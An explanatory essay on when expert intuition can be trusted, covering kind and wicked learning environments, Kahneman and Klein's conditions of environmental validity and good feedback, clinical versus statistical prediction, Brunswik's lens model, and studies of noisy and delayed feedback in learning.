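# Kind and wicked learning environments: when expert judgment can be validated, and whether the test works for AI

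## Two research traditions and one question about experts

The psychologist Robin Hogarth coined the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments. In a kind environment, the cases a person learns from match the cases they will later judge, apart from random error, so experience teaches the right lessons. In a wicked environment, the two sets of cases differ systematically, so experience misleads. The distinction comes from research on expertise, particularly on intuitive judgments, which come to mind without deliberate reasoning and without awareness of the cues behind them. A cue is any information, available before the outcome, that may help predict it. Doctors, investors and generals all make intuitive judgments, and the practical problem is knowing whose to rely on.

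Psychologists have worked on that problem in two camps. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, including Gary Klein, a leading figure, study experienced people at their jobs and are mostly impressed by their judgment. Daniel Kahneman is a leading figure in the other camp, heuristics and biases, which is named for the mental shortcuts people use in place of careful reasoning and the errors that follow. Researchers in this camp are mostly unimpressed by expert judgment. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They had expected to disagree on many points but found that they mostly agreed.

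### Chess masters, fire commanders and nurses

The admiring tradition started with chess. In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters usually spotted the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often failed to consider the best move at all. To find out what the masters were seeing, William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, had three players, from novice to master, copy a chess position in plain view and rebuild one from memory after a five-second look. They used the glances at the board in the first task and the long pauses in the second to identify the clusters of pieces that a player took in as a unit. They came to see chess skill as largely perceptual. They estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, and that a strong player needs about ten years of serious play to learn them.

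Klein applied the idea to firefighting in a study for the US Army. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. The commanders had 23 years of experience on average. The researchers divided 32 incidents, most of them difficult or unusual, into 156 decision points, where more than one course of action was possible. They found signs that the commander had compared options, as textbooks describe, at fewer than 12% of these points. At 127 of them, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded accordingly, usually in less than a minute. Many commanders did not feel that they had decided anything. To establish that there had been an alternative, the interviewers sometimes had to ask what bad option a novice might have tried.

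From these interviews Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model, which runs roughly like this:

1. The commander reads the scene: the smoke, the building, the people at risk, the crews to hand.
2. The scene matches a prototype, a general type of situation that the commander has built up from many past fires. The prototype brings with it expectations about what will happen next and a queue of usual responses, the most typical first.
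3. The commander takes the first response and, if there is time, imagines carrying it out here.
4. If the imagined run goes well, the commander gives the order. If it shows a flaw, the commander mends the plan, or drops it and takes the next one in the queue.
5. If events then depart from the expectations, the commander reads the scene afresh.

In one incident, a semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging on the metal supports of a road sign. The rescue commander first imagined using the standard harness, but rejected it because turning her around to fasten it would endanger her and the crew. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawback, and he could not think of a simple enough way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These fasten from behind, so he ordered one. He decided in under a minute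 and never compared two options with each other.

The belt was a poor choice. Ladder belts fit sturdy firefighters in heavy coats, so the woman slid through and fell, luckily into the arms of a ladder crew below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better. The mistake matters because Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide, and said explicitly that they were not studying whether the decisions were correct. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people decide quickly from memory, but the reader has to infer that they decide well, largely from their rank and long service.

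The work on nurses comes closer to a test, because their judgments can be checked against later laboratory results. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. The researchers took them through particular cases and compiled a list of the cues they used. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which then became part of a training programme for newcomers.

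### Intuition as recognition

One of Klein's commanders claimed to have a sixth sense, although none of this requires one. He had led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the heart of the fire, with little effect. The house was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. The real fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of the crew's leaving.

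Simon explained such feats more plainly in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992). A cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Intuition, he wrote, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In the same way, we recognise a friend at once, but we can't list the features that told us who it was, or describe them well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. Simon compared the expert's memory to an indexed encyclopedia of if-then rules, such as one that links a set of symptoms to a diagnosis. In the burning house, the cue was that the fire didn't fit the pattern, since a fire that hot should have been loud and should have yielded to water.

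The account also implies two conditions for a good intuition. The situation must contain something the expert can recognise, and the expert must have had the chance to learn the right response to it. Either condition can fail without the expert noticing.

### The case against expert judgment

The tradition of doubting expert judgment goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 gathered between 16 and 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, chiefly success in training, return to crime and recovery from severe mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*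 (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later rescored the exception as a tie. The formulas were often very simple. In one study, a clerk predicted students' first-term grades at the University of Minnesota from their high school rank and one aptitude score. Counsellors had both numbers, plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. For men, the clerk's predictions correlated with grades at 0.45 and the counsellors' at 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For women, both correlated at about 0.70.

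Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He describes the assessments in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011). In one test, eight men who did not know one another had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who sulked and who gave up. They felt they were seeing each man's true nature, and predicting how he would do as an officer felt easy. Every few months the training school sent back its commanders' opinions of the cadets, and each time the predictions proved barely better than guesses.

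When a new batch of candidates arrived, the assessors watched them at the wall and still felt as sure as before. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, in which people remain confident in a particular judgment even when they know that such judgments are nearly worthless.

### Best colleague or best formula

Careful researchers studied professionals for decades and came away with very different impressions, partly because they looked at different jobs. They also used different standards, and each standard made one answer easier to reach.

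Naturalistic researchers seldom have a score to measure experts by, so they usually rely on the opinion of colleagues, backed by some record of success. If other officers say that a fire would have spread less with a certain captain in charge, that captain counts as an expert. This method separates good practitioners from mediocre ones, but it can hardly reveal that a whole trade lacks skill, because some members of any trade will have the best reputation, even if the trade is predicting coin tosses. Reputation can also depend on a person's manner. In a later joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that people who reach high executive posts are good at making others feel confident in their judgment, even when there is no strong basis for it.

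Researchers who doubt expert judgment compare the professional with a formula that makes the best use of the same information. This is a much harder test than comparison with novices, because a clinician may outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula. The test also requires many similar cases and a measurable outcome, which excludes much of what experts do. For example, there was no formula for deciding when to leave a burning house. Only five of the studies in Meehl's collection reported results for individual clinicians. In the rest, the average could hide an unusually skilled clinician, although Meehl doubted that counting only the best clinicians would have changed the overall result much.

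One tradition largely compared the best practitioners with their colleagues, while the other largely compared typical practitioners with a formula, so both could be right about the same profession.

### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

In their joint paper, Kahneman and Klein asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They both accepted Simon's account and drew two conditions from it. The first is that the environment must contain cues with a stable relation to what happens next, which they call the validity of the environment. The second is that the judge must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and quick, clear feedback. People with enough talent will eventually develop real skill if both conditions hold, but if either fails, an intuition that proves right is right by luck. On this view, fire commanders and nurses meet both conditions,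 while people who pick individual stocks or forecast politics many years ahead do not. Kahneman and Klein credited Hogarth, among others, with identifying the conditions earlier.

Kahneman and Klein described their remaining differences as more emotional than intellectual. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts shown up, while Klein enjoys stories in which rigid procedures fail. When people resist a formula that would replace their judgment, Kahneman tends to see their resistance as an obstacle to overcome, and Klein tends to see it as a reason to be wary of the formula.

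In the interview, Klein and Kahneman seem to have differed in more than temperament. Klein conceded that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity, but thought them regular enough for executives to learn something from their intuitions. Kahneman would trust intuition mainly where the expert had dealt with the same thing many times, and advised executives to delay intuition for as long as possible. They also disagreed about checklists. Klein liked them for repetitive work in predictable settings, such as a pilot's preparations for take-off, while Kahneman thought people needed them most where predictability is low, to curb overconfidence. These disagreements are about the middle of the range, where many important decisions lie. The two conditions work well enough at the extremes, but they don't specify how much regularity is enough.

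### Why confidence is no test

An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is sound, because sound and unsound intuitions both come from memory, quickly and with nothing to distinguish them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone immediately thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, which is easy to check, yet about half the students at some of the best American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

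How confident people feel depends mainly on how coherent their story is. A few weak pieces of evidence that all point the same way make a coherent story, so they can produce more confidence than a large body of good but mixed evidence, as happened at the wall.

Evidence of poor performance doesn't reliably reduce experts' confidence in their judgment either. Kahneman obtained eight years of results for some 25 wealth advisers at a single firm, which based their bonuses on those results. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have ranked near the top each year. He correlated the rankings for all 28 pairs of years, and the average correlation was 0.01. The firm's executives did not dispute the figure, and as far as Kahneman could tell, they carried on as before.

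### Keeping score

Confidence isn't enough to validate a judgment, so someone has to compare judgments with results. This requires outcome feedback, which is what the judge later learns about how a case turned out. Suppose an assessor accepts 40 of 100 candidates for a course, and the school reports that 26 of the 40 finished. The assessor has outcome feedback on those 40 judgments but not on the 60 rejections.

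When judgments are probabilities, we can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a forecaster says "30% chance of rain" every morning for ten days and it rains on three of them, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But they don't help anyone choose which of those days to hold a picnic, because the forecast is the same every day.

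For that reason researchers often use the Brier score as well, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The forecaster above has three gaps of 0.7 and seven of 0.3, which gives a score of 0.21. Now let a rival say 60% on five of the days, including all three wet ones, and 0% on the other five. The rival is perfectly calibrated too, but scores 0.12, having told the wet days from the dry ones better. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which exactly doubles these figures.)

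We can test a judgment against its outcome only if the outcome occurs, someone records it, and it can be clearly attributed to that judgment. The wealth advisers were easy to score and showed no sign of differing in skill. The fire commander on the overpass very likely had skill, but nobody could rerun the rescue with another officer in charge. An AI system that gives advice raises the same difficulty because it can produce a fluent, coherent answer whether or not the answer is right. Which decisions let us find out whether the person or system making them is any good?

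## How regular the environment must be

Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition is a valid environment, because there is nothing to learn without a stable relation between cues and outcomes, or between cues and the results of possible actions. The cues have to be identifiable in principle, even if the judge can't name them. A burning building very likely shows early signs that it is about to collapse. Public information very likely contains no such signs that a share is about to rise, because traders who spotted them would already have bought the share and driven up its price. Kahneman and Klein use the term "zero validity" for environments where outcomes are effectively unpredictable, and they include share prices and long-range political forecasts.

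### Valid environments can be uncertain and difficult

An environment can be highly valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands but can tell favourable bets from unfavourable ones, and choosing the favourable ones wins money over a long evening. Kahneman and Klein therefore count poker and bridge as highly valid. According to *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), the probabilities that experienced bridge players state match the actual frequencies almost perfectly. Kahneman and Klein also include warfare, because they think better moves reliably improve the chances of success. That may be true, but they offer no data for it, and it is hard to see how anyone would collect them.

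A valid environment can also be very hard to master. Chess is one example. Another is a word puzzle that Kahneman and Klein borrow from a test of creativity, in which the solver looks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". The associations are regular and widely shared, so everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it, but few people find it themselves.

A valid environment does not guarantee an accurate judge. Baseball scouts had every opportunity to learn which young players would succeed, but Kahneman and Klein, drawing on Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, report that scouts often ignored important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks. Someone in an unpredictable environment can also judge accurately for a while through luck. We therefore need to measure the judge's skill and the environment's regularity separately.

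### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik provided a way to do this in the 1950s, and Ledyard Tucker formulated its standard equation in 1964. Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the true outcome and the person's judgment. Both depend on the same cues, so a researcher can ask how the cues relate to the outcome, how they relate to the judgment, and how well the two relations agree.

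Kaufmann (2009), in *Flesh on the bones*, explains the model through a teacher who reads short profiles of pupils, with cues such as reading ability and family background, and estimates how well each will read at the end of the year. The researcher waits for the real test scores and then fits two linear formulas, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. One formula predicts the pupils' scores from the cues. The other predicts the teacher's estimates from the same cues. The lens model equation combines them:

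r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

All the terms are correlations:

- r is the teacher's accuracy, the correlation between the estimates and the real scores.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, or how closely the best linear formula can match the real scores. It puts a number on validity.
- Rs is the teacher's consistency, or how closely a linear formula can match the teacher's own estimates. A teacher who weighs the cues differently on a tired afternoon has a lower Rs.
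- G is the agreement between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the teacher gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the agreement between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the teacher picks up something real that the formulas miss, such as a cue missing from the profile or a telling combination of cues.

Suppose that C is 0, G is 0.9, Re is 0.6 and Rs is 0.8. The teacher knows the right weights quite well and applies them fairly consistently, but accuracy is only 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.54. Perfect weights as well would raise it to 0.60, the highest accuracy possible with these cues. If Re were 0.3 and the teacher just as skilled, accuracy would fall by half, to about 0.22.

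So in the equation, accuracy shrinks in proportion to Re, with no threshold below which skill is impossible. How much regularity is enough depends on what the judgment is for and on the alternative, which in many professions is a formula.

### Models that outperform the people they copy

The example implies that a formula that copies the teacher's usual weights and applies them consistently can predict better than the teacher, because inconsistency lowers the teacher's accuracy. In the equation, the copy's accuracy is G·Re. The copy loses whatever accuracy the teacher gained through C, so it predicts better only if that gain is smaller than the teacher's loss from inconsistency. With the figures above, a teacher whose C was 0.3 would score 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the copy.

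Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested which of the two effects is larger in practice, using the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on a personality questionnaire with 11 scales. The patients already had a clear diagnosis of one or the other. Clinicians at the time believed that the answer lay in subtle patterns across the scales, which should have made a simple weighted sum of the scales a poor substitute for their judgment. Goldberg fitted such a sum to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared its accuracy with the psychologist's.

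| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible linear formula for these patients (Re) | 0.46 |
| Simple formula that adds three scales and subtracts two | 0.44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Typical copy of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

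The copy was more accurate than the original for 86% of the psychologists. The margins were small, but when Goldberg fitted the copies to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the remaining patients, the copies still did better 72% of the time. The psychologists did pick up something beyond the weighted sum, since C was 0.08, but this improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it.

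Averaging the 29 sets of ratings helped more than copying a typical psychologist. Individual fluctuations cancel out in an average, and consistency rose from 0.77 to 0.89. A copy of the average did no better than the average itself. But Goldberg pointed out that averaging requires every clinician to judge every case.

The top row of the table matters most for the question of validity. Even the best linear use of these profiles reached an accuracy of only 0.46, so much of the gap between the psychologists' 0.28 and a perfect score came from the questionnaire.

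Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, the psychologist who introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked", later collected studies of this type in *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007). It covered 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. (The 2008 journal version, which has the same title, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reports the same broad pattern.) On average, accuracy was 0.55, Re was 0.79, consistency was 0.80 and G was 0.81. Copies of the judges would have scored 0.64, so Goldberg's result was not limited to the psychologists he studied.

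One of their findings is hard to reconcile with Kahneman and Klein's claim that skill needs a regular environment. If the claim is right, people in noisy environments should have worse weights and be less consistent. But across all the tasks, the predictability of the environment (Re) had almost no correlation with the quality of people's weights (G, −0.01) or with their consistency (Rs, 0.08). People in noisy settings were less accurate, but they used the available information about as well as people in predictable settings did.

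I would not read too much into this, though, because 208 of the tasks were laboratory exercises. Only 50 of those had more than three cues, and experimenters usually supplied the cues, whereas professionals have to find their own among many distractions. In the 48 field studies, judges were clearly more consistent where the environment was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52), though they did not reliably weight the cues better. This partly supports Kahneman and Klein in the settings most like those they wrote about.

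### When a formula does better than an expert

A formula fitted to real outcomes is harder for a judge to beat than a model that copies the judge, because it can also correct the judge's weights. Meehl started the comparison between judges and such formulas. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues updated his tally with 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. The formulas had some of their largest leads in predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

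Kahneman and Klein reject the common claim that these figures prove experts incompetent. They point out that most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, and that the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the experts. They also know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians overlooked a strong cue that the formula used. Half the comparisons were ties, though a tie still gives an employer reason to prefer the formula, which usually costs far less than the clinician.

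*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that formulas do better than clinical intuition even with crude weights, such as equal weights for every cue. If so, the formulas' advantage can't come mainly from sophisticated statistics, and much of it must come from applying the same rule every time.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas clearly outperform people when validity is either very low or very high. Where it is very low, people have trouble noticing weak regularities, and even more trouble applying them consistently when each case seems unique. A formula gains a small but steady advantage. Where validity is very high, people can get nearly everything right, and machines do better only because people's attention occasionally lapses. Their example is the automatic train at an airport. Between these extremes, strong cues exist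 but may be hard to measure or combine, and skilled people can do as well as formulas.

The argument about the high end is easy to accept, but the claim that low validity especially favours formulas assumes that people get worse at using cues as the cues get weaker. If people used weak cues as well as strong ones, the formula's lead would shrink as validity fell. With the teacher's figures, the best formula leads by 0.17 when Re is 0.6 and by only 0.08 when it is 0.3. Karelaia and Hogarth found that replacing judges with copies gained more in predictable environments. The field studies suggest that people become less consistent as cues get weaker, but the evidence is thinner than the confident rule implies.

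Formulas also have requirements of their own, which defenders of expert judgment rightly stress. Kahneman and Klein list five:

- confidence that the formula includes the right variables
- an outcome that someone can measure reliably
- a body of similar past cases
- enough benefit to justify the cost of building it
- conditions unlikely to change so much that the formula goes out of date

Personal loan decisions are well suited to a formula. Defaults are rare and therefore hard to predict, but banks can learn from many past loans whose outcomes they know. Kahneman and Klein consider the switch from loan officers to formulas an unequivocal improvement. They still want a person to monitor any formula and notice when conditions change, though they admit that people who supervise automatic systems tend to become passive.

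### Can anyone recognise low validity in advance?

The condition would be most useful if we could apply it before relying on an expert. Sometimes we can do this without a study. We know that there is no skill in calling a fair coin, and the argument about share prices is similarly based on the structure of the market. In most cases we have no such argument. Kahneman and Klein concede that determining validity is "not always easy", and their own example of zero validity, long-range political forecasting, was recognized as one only after a study lasting about 15 years.

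In that case they reasoned backwards, inferring that the trouble was probably in the environment because the experts consistently failed to do better than newspaper readers. The guess is reasonable but risks being circular. If the only evidence that an environment is unpredictable is that experts fail in it, then "experts fail in unpredictable environments" is true by definition, and no one can use it to predict where experts will fail.

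When every known expert fails to predict an outcome, the lens model allows for several explanations. The outcome may be unpredictable, which is the only explanation that would justify giving up on predicting it. It may be predictable from cues that nobody has thought to collect. Or the cues may be available, and the experts may have learned the wrong weights for them or applied the weights inconsistently.

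Kahneman and Klein think the last explanation is unlikely where the cues are simple and strong, because people with enough experience and quick feedback will normally find them unless the feedback is misleading. But whole professions have been wrong for a long time. Larrick and Feiler mention the doctors who bled their patients for centuries, and the baseball teams that overvalued speed and undervalued power and patience at bat until statistical analysts corrected them. Baseball is especially hard to square with Kahneman and Klein's view because it has clear outcomes and a great many games. Talent was predictable even though the scouts had failed to predict it.

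### The Fragile Families Challenge

One way to rule out poor learners as the reason for poor predictions is to give the same data to many very good ones. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues did this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), using an American study that followed more than 4,000 families for 15 years from the birth of a child. They gave 160 research teams the data from birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had suffered material hardship in the past year (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). The teams' methods ranged from conventional statistics to machine learning.

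The best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of the errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique. Because different methods went wrong on the same children, it is hard to blame the methods. The shared errors suggest that the data lacked the information needed to predict those children's outcomes, or at least did not contain it in a form that any available method could use.

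It doesn't show whether the information existed anywhere. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, treats it as plausible that lives are inherently unpredictable over a gap of six years, since so much can happen between the last measurement and the outcome. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, points to sparse and noisy outcome data as the cause. If a survey measures perseverance badly at age 15, nobody can predict the result well, however orderly the child's development has been.

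Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families in depth to look for causes that the data could not reveal. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, they combined the interviews with a standard way of splitting up prediction error. The usual version separates the error that would remain even with perfect use of the recorded information from the error that comes from learning imperfectly from a limited number of cases. More data and better algorithms can reduce only the second part. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that we should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

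With only six outcomes, the organisers may have happened to pick hard ones. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (October 2026) makes that less likely. Researchers trained thousands of models for each outcome, and millions in all, using the same survey and evaluation method throughout. The models predicted poorly across hundreds of outcomes, so the problem is not confined to a few. To find out whether better cues would help, researchers would have to keep the outcome fixed and change the source of data.

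### Validity depends on the cues

Re, the number researchers calculate to measure validity, depends on which cues they include as well as on the environment. Before anyone wrote down the signs the neonatal nurses were using, a researcher working from the medical literature would have left some of them out, and might well have rated infections in the same infants as less predictable than they were. Kahneman and Klein's description of validity as the "causal and statistical structure" of the environment makes it sound like a fact about the environment alone.

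Traces of this problem appear in Karelaia and Hogarth's data. C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this to mean that the judges were using information that the researchers had left out of their formulas. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who found their own cues were also more accurate, at 0.62 against 0.46. When judges have such extra information, the measured Re understates what they can know.

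Larrick and Feiler define Re more broadly, as the predictability of an outcome given all available cues. This is closer to what we want to know, but nobody ever has all the cues. High validity is easier to establish than low validity, because a formula that predicts new cases well proves that the environment is at least that predictable, while a formula's failure is much weaker evidence that the environment is unpredictable. We should therefore distrust any claim that a field is unpredictable unless it names the cues, the outcome and the time between them. The Fragile Families results are evidence that survey answers up to age nine are a poor guide to a teenager's grades, but they don't show that a teacher who sees the child every day would do as badly, or that nobody could find better cues. A new blood test can make a disease more predictable without changing the disease, and so can an AI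 system that detects cues people miss.

The choice of which outcome to predict matters just as much. In Larrick and Feiler's example, American football experts can estimate the margin of victory well enough that their point spreads match the results over many games. But they can't predict which team will do better than the spread, because the spread already reflects what they know. Professional teams face a similar difficulty in recruiting college players. The players their scouts rate highly tend to have better careers, so the scouts have skill. But every team pays for good scouting and has learned the same cues, so none reliably chooses better than its rivals.

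## What makes feedback good enough to learn from

Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". This involves several requirements, each of which can fail separately. The judge needs enough cases and must learn how each one turned out while its details are still available. The reports must be accurate and cover the cases the judge turned down as well as those accepted. The judge must be able to tell which judgment led to which result. People cope quite well without some of these, but hardly at all without others.

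### How much practice

A judge who has seen too few cases can't tell a real cue from a coincidence, and may never have met the rare situations that matter most. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged. Even a firefighter with decades of experience may have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

No fixed number of hours is enough for every skill. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for chess masters, but a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Larrick and Feiler report that some players have become grandmasters in 3,000 hours. The 10,000-hour figure comes from people who succeeded, and gifted people are more likely to keep going, so it is a poor guide to what an average person would need. Practice also teaches less as it gets easier, so 10,000 hours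 of tennis against beginners won't produce a champion.

People can get perfect feedback on a huge number of cases and still learn nothing from it. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, describe a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands in a working week, each with an immediate and unambiguous result. When Wagenaar and Keren asked them how often certain types of hand occur, the dealers were no better calibrated than other people. Wagenaar and Keren suggested that dealers have no motive to pay attention to these frequencies. If they are right, learning from feedback also requires attention.

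### Learning from noisy outcomes

Psychologists have studied how people learn from outcomes using a simple experiment. The participant sees some cues, such as the size of a circle and the position of a pointer, predicts a number from them, and then sees the right answer before the next case. The experimenter has generated the answers from a formula, usually with random error added, and so knows how accurate a perfect learner could be. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on experiments of this type.

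Some of the results are encouraging. In 1965 Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The participants' predictions correlated with the answers at about 0.73, and the best possible correlation was 0.83. They gave the cues weights of roughly 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, against ideal weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and after the first 40 trials the weights were reliably in the right order. In a companion experiment with nurses, the researchers reversed the cues' importance halfway through, without warning. The nurses ranked the original cues correctly within 20 trials, but needed more than 40 after the change.

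The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer was much more pessimistic. In one 1974 experiment, 32 pairs of students learned to make predictions from two cues. They could learn from each other and from the outcomes, but they did not find the best strategy. In another experiment, with 128 students, he found that the shortfall came from inconsistency, which grew as the task became less predictable. This agrees with the field studies in which professionals were less consistent in noisier environments. He also found no sign that the students had learned the right weights when the cues were correlated with each other and the task was noisy.

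Brehmer proposed that people look for a rule that gives the right answer every time. They start with the most familiar rule, usually "the more of this, the more of that". In a noisy task even the correct rule often gives wrong answers, so people abandon it, try another and later come back to the first. Warning them about the uncertainty doesn't seem to help. With two colleagues, Brehmer gave four groups of nine students different amounts of information about the uncertainty in the task, and the groups performed equally well. In another experiment, students who knew how much error to expect from the best strategy did worse than students who didn't.

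People can still learn when feedback is noisy, though the noise makes them erratic. By 1980 Brehmer had concluded that people do not learn optimal strategies from experience, even with massive practice. That may be true, but people can do well without an optimal strategy. After 200 trials, Peterson's participants reached almost 90% of the accuracy available to them.

The same seems to hold when the feedback contains mistakes, as when a school records a dropout as a graduate. Holzworth summarises a 1973 experiment in which Connolly and Miklausich compared three levels of error in the reported answers. More error led to worse performance, mainly because people became less consistent, and there was some evidence that what they had learned was less stable. A learner cannot tell a wrong report from bad luck, but the school can fix wrong reports by keeping better records. Errors that are all in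 the same direction are more serious, because further practice reinforces the wrong lesson.

### Missing outcomes

A manager rarely finds out how the people she turned down would have done, just as the assessor heard nothing about the 60 rejected candidates. If she hires only graduates of elite universities and 80% of them succeed, she may conclude that an elite degree predicts success. But if 80% of the applicants without one would also have succeeded, it doesn't, and she can't find this out by hiring more elite graduates.

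In other cases the outcome is only partly visible. Suppose a shop orders 100 coats each winter. If it sells 80, the owner knows that demand was 80. If it sells all 100, she knows only that demand was at least 100. If demand is 80 one winter and 140 the next, average demand is 110, but her sales average 90. Larrick and Feiler report an experiment they ran with a colleague named Tong, in which people facing this problem underestimated average demand, even with training in the basics of supply chain management and a reward for accuracy.

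The judge doesn't need to see every outcome, though, only a fair sample. If the manager hired a few candidates at random, or traced some of those she had rejected, she could learn whether her cues worked. Organisations seldom hire at random, because it means knowingly hiring some people who look unsuitable.

### Delays of a few seconds

The most direct experiments on delayed feedback test how people learn categories. A participant sees a shape, assigns it to category A or B and then hears whether the answer was right. In rule-based tasks, people can put the correct rule into words, for example "large circles with steep lines belong to A". In information-integration tasks, the answer depends on a combination of features that is hard to describe. People who master these tasks can't easily say how they do it, so these tasks are the better model of intuitive judgment.

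COVIS, a theory developed by Ashby, Maddox and colleagues, assigns the two kinds of learning to different systems in the brain. A verbal system tests rules, while a procedural system gradually links what the person sees to a response. The procedural system depends on cells in the tail of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. When an answer proves right, a pulse of dopamine strengthens the link, but only if it arrives while the cells involved are still active, which is just a few seconds. The theory therefore predicts that even a short delay in feedback will impair procedural learning but not rule learning.

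Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, tested this prediction with delays of 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds. Participants who received delayed feedback learned essentially nothing in the information-integration task. Smith, Boomer and colleagues, in *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, held back all feedback until the end of a block of trials, then presented the successes together and the failures together. This did not impair rule-based learning, but it eliminated information-integration learning, and participants in that task fell back on simple rules that suited it badly.

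The harm from delayed feedback depends on what happens during the wait, so these results don't rule out acquiring an intuition at work from an outcome that takes more than ten seconds to arrive. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, ran four experiments in which an image, called a mask, filled the gap between the answer and the feedback. Delay harmed learning with one kind of mask, but not with a fixed pattern that looked less like the shapes participants were learning. The harm was also smaller when participants who answered wrongly found out which category was correct. A Chinese study, *反馈延迟与掩蔽类型对知觉类别学习的影响* (roughly, "The effect of feedback delay and mask type on perceptual category learning"), compared delays of half a second and three seconds and likewise found that the harm depended on the mask.

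COVIS does not explain why the mask should matter. A more natural reading is that seeing a similar image interferes with the memory of the case, so the learner remembers little of it when the feedback arrives. In a clinic, the next patient might have the same effect. A doctor who sees 20 people with coughs before the first test result comes back may struggle to remember what was distinctive about the first patient.

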